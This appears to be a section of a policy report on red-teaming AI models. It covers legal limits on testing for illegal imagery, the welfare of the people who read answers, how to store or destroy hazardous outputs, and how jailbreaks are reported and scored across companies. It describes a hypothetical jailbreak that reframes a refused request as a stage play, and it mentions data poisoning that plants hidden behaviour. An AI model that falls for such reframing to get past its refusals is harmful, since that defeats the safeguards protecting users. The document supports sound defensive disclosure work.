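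A chemist would catch more of the mistakes in a model's answer, but if she wrote down corrections, the corrected answer would be more dangerous than the original. A research team can ask her for only a score instead, but then other researchers can't see the reasons for it. Anthropic avoided some of this problem in its first bounty trial by comparing each answer with one from a model without safeguards. This comparison shows how much the safeguards held back, though the answer from the model without safeguards may itself have been wrong.

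Proxy questions test for dangerous knowledge without asking for a harmful answer. WMDP's questions cover knowledge that a weapon-maker would need but that is safe to print. The *Beam Model Technical Report* used WMDP's chemistry questions in November 2026, checking which of the listed answers the model gave the highest probability. The model writes no instructions, so nobody has to read or store any. The report warns that the score does not show whether a model would help someone in conversation or could apply its knowledge to a multi-step task.

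A jailbreak researcher could still use such questions to check her attack. If a model normally gets 80% of them right but only 50% after the attack prompt, the attack has probably made the model worse at chemistry, and she should be less confident that its weapons answers would work.

### Images that are illegal to make

Sexual images of children need separate treatment, because in many countries making or possessing them is a crime whatever the purpose. A tester who gets a model to produce one may therefore have broken the law.

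American law is unclear about some AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that one federal statute covers computer-generated images only if they are legally obscene. Riana Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concluded that the US Constitution protects some of this material as speech but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls. A tester cannot know beforehand whether an image will be legal.

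Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that there is no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether models can generate this material. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk was hindering such tests at mainstream AI companies. The report drew on 52 interviews, but many were with teachers, police officers and others who do not build models. An engineer at Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, told Mithani that his team would do more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky.

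Thorn suggests an indirect test. If a model can depict both children and naked adults, testers should assume it can combine them. The test avoids making an illegal image, but it cannot show whether a safeguard would block a determined user. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises testers to imitate real offenders' methods while staying within the law, and these aims can conflict.

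The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) exempts online services from the state's ban for images they generate during good-faith testing, though federal law still applies. The testing must take place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer, so an independent tester probably gets no protection. The law firm Orrick gives the effective date as 21 July 2025.

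Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could act faster by issuing a public letter, but a later administration could withdraw it. She suggested limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors to keep out impostors. That would solve the companies' problem but leave independent testers without immunity. A safe harbor would also only permit testing, not require it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports a change in the law but expresses doubt that xAI, as it was then, had much interest in making its model safer.

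Two Senate bills address related issues but do not offer that protection. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* would shield companies from lawsuits when they search training data for illegal images and remove them, but it does not cover testing a finished model. Senator Mark Warner's *SAFE AI Act* (2026) would set up a voluntary federal testing program for vendors. It would also ban tools designed and promoted for defeating the controls that stop models from producing these images. Developers could sue, and those who won could choose fixed damages of $50,000. The bill has no exemption for testers, though the ban would probably not cover a general jailbreak that nobody promotes for this purpose.

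Britain went further by proposing a defence for authorised testers on 12 November 2025. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) says the defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Two weeks after the proposal, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted under existing law (Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

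The proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. The section protects nobody until ministers make regulations that create the defence. These regulations can also set conditions, charge fees and withdraw a tester's authorisation, but none appear to have been made yet. Academics could qualify, since the Act does not restrict who may apply, but they would need the government's approval first.

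The same Act makes it an offence to make or possess a "thing" made or adapted for creating these images, punishable by up to five years in prison. This offence had not come into force by August 2026. A "thing" includes electronic information, so a saved attack prompt written for this purpose could arguably count. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that researchers who publish a model may also risk criminal liability for what users do with it.

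Until the law changes, an independent tester is safest leaving this subject out of her study and removing any such requests from datasets she borrows. If an illegal image appears by accident, she should stop the test, copy nothing and get legal advice immediately on how to report it.

### The people who read the answers

Reading thousands of chatbot answers can be distressing, even when the answers are lawful. University ethics boards mainly protect the people a study collects data about, and a study of chatbots may not collect data about anyone. A board could therefore approve the study without asking who will read 6,000 answers about torture or suicide.

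There is good evidence of emotional harm among content moderators, police officers and data labellers who see child abuse imagery. It is much less clear whether people who read jailbroken text suffer in the same way. Most of this text is less shocking than a photograph, but red-teamers, unlike moderators, also have to think up the abuse themselves.

Automatic graders reduce the number of answers people have to read, but people still have to check the grading. If a grader scores all 6,000 answers and the team reads 300 chosen at random, the team can estimate the grader's error rate to within about six percentage points. The team can also tell the people who read answers what to expect before they agree to help, let them skip subjects, and pay them in full if they stop. Conference reviewers deserve similar care, so the worst examples belong in a separate file with a warning.

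### Sorting one study's files

Suppose a team has tested an attack on two companies' chatbots using 200 requests, 20 of them detailed questions about biological weapons. One company has blocked the attack and the other has not. The team could sort its files like this.

| File | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 180 ordinary requests, the general rubric and all the scores | Publish | They teach attackers little, and others need them to repeat the comparison |
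| The 20 biology questions and their answer key | Gate, through a government institute | The questions point to the difficult steps and the key explains them |
| The working attack prompts | Gate until the second company has a fix | Anyone could put a new request into them |
| Sample answers for the paper | Redact | Readers can see that the model complied without seeing the instructions |
| Full answers to the ordinary requests | Gate | Another team may want to rescore them with a better grader |
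| Full answers to the biology questions | Destroy after a second expert has scored them | They would help an attacker far more than another researcher |
| Readers' private notes about distress | Destroy once any support has ended | They are personal and nobody needs them to check the result |

Before deleting the biology answers, the team can record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the second expert later questions a score, the hash can show whether a surviving copy is the one she graded. The team can delete only its own copies, and the chatbots' developers may keep theirs for longer.

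## Can flaws be recorded and shared across companies?

The team in that example has to warn two companies about one attack, because neither is likely to pass the report on. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for their 2026 paper on FLARE-AI and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, also points out in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a flaw in one model may never check the others. An attacker can then use the same method on a model whose developer has never heard of it.

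### The 2025 proposal for a coordination centre

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a common reporting system. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Longpre and Appel, two of the lead authors, summarise its recommendations for testers and developers.

Testers get a checklist for good-faith research and a standard form, the AI Flaw Report. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), the rules for this research come from software security and require testers to do no harm to users, protect their privacy and report flaws responsibly.

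The paper includes legal wording that companies can adopt to commit not to sue a researcher if there is no evidence that she broke their published rules. It also proposes that developers pay "flaw bounties" for safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security holes. They would replace the usual email address with an interface where people can report flaws anonymously and track their reports. HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell such interfaces, and employees of both helped write the paper.

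The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could act on it. That might include the companies that supplied the training data, developed the model, host it or built an app on it, as well as government agencies. A researcher working alone may not know whom to warn, because companies often build a model into a product without saying so. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. The centre would set the delay for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for more time.

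In April 2025, the authors were discussing a pilot of the centre with partners. No such centre seems to have opened since, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for a similar body. The form has made more progress. In July 2026, several of the same authors released FLARE-AI, a website that turns a researcher's answers into a report that software can read and offers to send it to several organisations at once. Zhu and colleagues described it at launch as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff can check whether other companies have the same flaw and coordinate disclosure.

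### One report for three models

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each sell a model that refuses to explain magic tricks. A researcher finds that all three models explain a trick if she asks for a stage play about it. Her report, using the main fields of the 2025 form, might look like this.

| Field | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | A's model on its website, B's through its API, and C's inside a theatre-ticket app |
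| Time | 3 March, 09:00 to 11:30 UTC |
| Description | The model explains a trick in a stage play after refusing a direct request |
| How to reproduce it | New conversation each time, default settings, prompts attached |
| How often it happens | 41 of 50 attempts on A, 33 on B and 6 on C. Direct requests never worked |
| Policy it violates | Each developer's rule against revealing tricks |
| Tags for setting priorities | Affects several developers; no known harm yet; someone could misuse it |

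The success rates matter most for C. If the attack works 12% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has more than a one-in-four chance of seeing it fail every time and closing the report. If C's engineers know that it worked in 6 of 50 attempts, they know to try it more than ten times.

C's engineers also need to know that she used the ticket app, since the fault could lie in the app's settings. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where she was, but most forms collect only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, but among the systems surveyed, only CERT/CC and Google ask for this.

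Researchers wanted a short form while recipients wanted a detailed one, so FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing only those that fit the case. It also renamed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the old label sounded as if the person reporting was admitting to a violation.

### Why most jailbreaks have no CVE number

Software security already has a shared catalogue of flaws, the CVE program, run by the American non-profit MITRE. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* describes the US cybersecurity agency CISA as the program's only sponsor. The program authorises organisations to assign numbers to flaws within an agreed scope, usually their own products. Each record names the affected product and often links to a separate list of types of weakness.

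That list has an entry for prompt injection. In late 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency team, showed 32 CVE records under it. The FLARE-AI paper counted only two records related to machine learning, so its figure is either out of date or based on a narrower definition. The CVE catalogue therefore accepts some flaws in AI products.

OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems in a model's behaviour.

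NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this kind of exclusion by comparing models to databases. If a website passes a stranger's commands straight to its database, the fault is in the website, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise doing what its training led it to do, and that the surrounding application should have caught the request. It would assign a CVE to a model only in rare cases, such as when someone has poisoned the training data to plant a hidden behaviour in one set of weights.

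This argument works well for a company that downloads a model and builds an app around it, but less well when one company runs both the model and the app. ChatGPT is an application with filters around a model, so by NVIDIA's reasoning a jailbreak that gets past those filters could be a flaw in ChatGPT.

NVIDIA also asks whether a CVE number would help users identify and fix the problem. For the stage-play jailbreak, it would help little. A company running version 2.3 of a program can learn from a CVE record that it should install 2.4. Customers of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using and have nothing to install. After a fix, nobody outside the company hosting the model can run the old version to check the report. It is also unclear whether the researcher has found one flaw or three, and whether C or the ticket seller should assign the number for the app.

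The CVE program has little spare capacity for such questions. Participants at a July 2026 forum told the program that AI-assisted bug hunting was adding work at every stage, including assigning CVE numbers (CVE Program, 2026). The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give AI companies a larger role, but for vulnerabilities they discover with AI, not for jailbreaks of their own models.

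CERT/CC can publish a vulnerability note instead, as it did for jailbreaks in 2025. A note can cover many companies at once, so it suits the stage-play jailbreak better than a record tied to one product.

### What the existing registries hold

Several other organisations collect reports of flaws in any company's AI products. The table draws on the FLARE-AI survey, which examined most of the forms in the second half of 2025.

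| Registry | What it records | Where entries come from | Required fields, out of total | Shares reports with others who need them | Makes them public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Security, ethics and performance failures | Users' submissions | 6 of 13–19 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS incident sharing | Attacks on AI systems | Reports about any company's system | 15 of 53 | Yes | No |
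| AI Incident Database | Harm and near misses involving AI | Submissions based on news coverage | 7 of 19 | No | Yes |
| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | Jailbreaks and other AI flaws | Bounty hunters | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities, including some in AI | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | 13 of 23–29 | Yes | Yes |

ATLAS has the longest incident form in the survey. It is best known for a separate public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI.

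The registries differ too much for a comparison of their sizes to be useful. The AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event, so its total measures publicised harm. A jailbreak that a researcher reports quietly and a developer fixes would not normally appear there, although that is the best outcome. AVID could list it, but the researcher would still have to warn the developers herself.

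CERT/CC and 0DIN both pass on reports and publish flaws, so they come closest to the centre that the 2025 paper proposed, but neither was suited to taking every kind of report. CERT/CC deals with vulnerabilities, which may not include flaws such as a chatbot giving women worse career advice, and many AI researchers had not heard of it. 0DIN pays bounties, so it has to choose which reports to buy.

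Moving entries between registries is also difficult because the registries classify flaws differently. AVID sorts by the kind of failure, while others sort by the attacker's method or the harm to people. FLARE-AI can convert its reports into several of the registries' formats, but it cannot fill in details the researcher left out.

### Scoring severity

Any shared list of jailbreaks would keep growing. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts. Developers therefore need a way to decide which reports to deal with first.

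0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 with this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3Q)

V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and M is the share of tested models it works on. S is the share of forbidden subjects it works for, or zero if nobody can adapt it to another subject. Q is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1.

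Suppose the researcher tried her stage play on ten models from five companies. It broke three of them, each from a different company, worked only for magic tricks and got answers of 80% quality. It would score 10 × (0.15 + 0.045 + 0 + 0.24), or 4.35. If it had broken only A's model, it would have scored 3.05.

Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks does not consider how many companies a jailbreak affects. Its measure of breadth counts only the kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with. Affecting more companies could even lower a jailbreak's score, because the scale gives fewer points for abilities that attackers can already get from other widely available tools. The draft does not say whether a competitor's model counts as such a tool if the same jailbreak works on it. If it does, each affected company could rate the jailbreak as minor because it also works on the others' models.

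The draft has five levels, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can raise a rating above the calculated level, for instance if one answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it. That rule limits the temptation to play down a report, though the company still assigns the points.

Resilient Cyber makes two criticisms based on experience with software scores. First, a technique's score leaves out where the model is running, even though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Second, the article doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it grades. It prefers a neutral owner such as OWASP, a security non-profit whose own AI scoring system had reached version 0.8 by July 2026. The article's author is a founding member of that scoring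 project, but the concern about ownership is sound, since developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack.

### What developers tell each other

Developers can share flaws privately through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, all its member firms signed an agreement to share information voluntarily, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

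The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. Members share these through a confidential channel, partly to protect trade secrets and to keep competitors within antitrust law. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies outside the Forum.

This suggests that the FLARE-AI survey, which looked for public signs of sharing, may have underestimated how much sharing takes place. But the update does not include how many jailbreaks members shared, who contributed them or how many led to a fix. A researcher who reports a flaw to OpenAI still cannot know whether Anthropic will learn of it, so she has to report it to both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. Publishing totals would not reveal any prompts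 and would reveal little about any one company.

Developers also brief governments. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described these briefings as voluntary and often informal, and called for clearer legal protections to encourage more of them. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let the government test the new safeguards. It also agreed to join a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but none of these promises obliges it to warn a competitor.

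### Would a public list guide attackers?

A public list of working jailbreaks would be useful to criminals, and Google has already seen North Korean hackers use AI to work through catalogued software flaws. The FLARE-AI paper warns that even a private central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not keeping the reports, but a centre that manages publication dates would have to store them.

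Supporters reply that a registry can delay an entry or leave out the details. The CVE program can already reserve a number for a flaw while it is secret, so that everyone working on a fix can refer to it, and fill in the public record later. A jailbreak registry could give the prompts to the developers and publish only a description.

How much a description gives away depends on the attack. Anyone who reads that a request written as a stage play gets past a model's refusals can try it, just as anyone could try jailbreak poems after reading the title of the paper on them. An entry for the stage play might therefore be limited to the fact that a change of literary form weakens three models' safeguards. Customers comparing the three models would lose little, because they mainly want to know whether each developer has fixed the problem.

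If an entry shows that A and B have fixed the flaw and C has not, it puts pressure on C but also helps attackers choose C's model as a target. A registry could instead publish totals for each developer, such as the number of serious reports and the typical time to a fix, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. Totals put less pressure on developers to fix any single flaw, but they are much harder for attackers to exploit.

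The registry also needs rules on who can submit jailbreaks and who can see them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would check the identity of everyone who submits one, whereas FLARE-AI lets people report anonymously. Identity checks would discourage false reports but also put off researchers who fear losing their accounts. Leaks are probably the greater danger, because each additional company that receives the full prompts before a fix could leak them. A registry should therefore send the prompts only to those who can block the attack and give everyone else a summary.

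### Signs that a registry works

The number of entries would be a poor measure of how many distinct flaws had been found, since people can file the same trick many times. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports could flood the system.

The clearest success would be a fix at a company that the researcher never contacted. To measure this, testers could take jailbreaks that researchers reported to only one developer, try them on other developers' models the same day, and try them again a month later along with some reworded versions. Suppose 60 jailbreaks initially worked on a second company's model. If 50 still work a month later, the reports are not reaching the company or the company is ignoring them. If only 15 do, the registry may be the reason. Developers also replace their models often, which can remove a flaw by accident, so the testers should compare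 companies that receive the registry's reports with companies that do not.

Duplicate reports would also be informative once the registry had grouped them. If four people independently report the stage play within a month, attackers have probably found it too, so the developers have a reason to fix it sooner. At present, those four reports might go to four different companies, each of which would think it had the only one.
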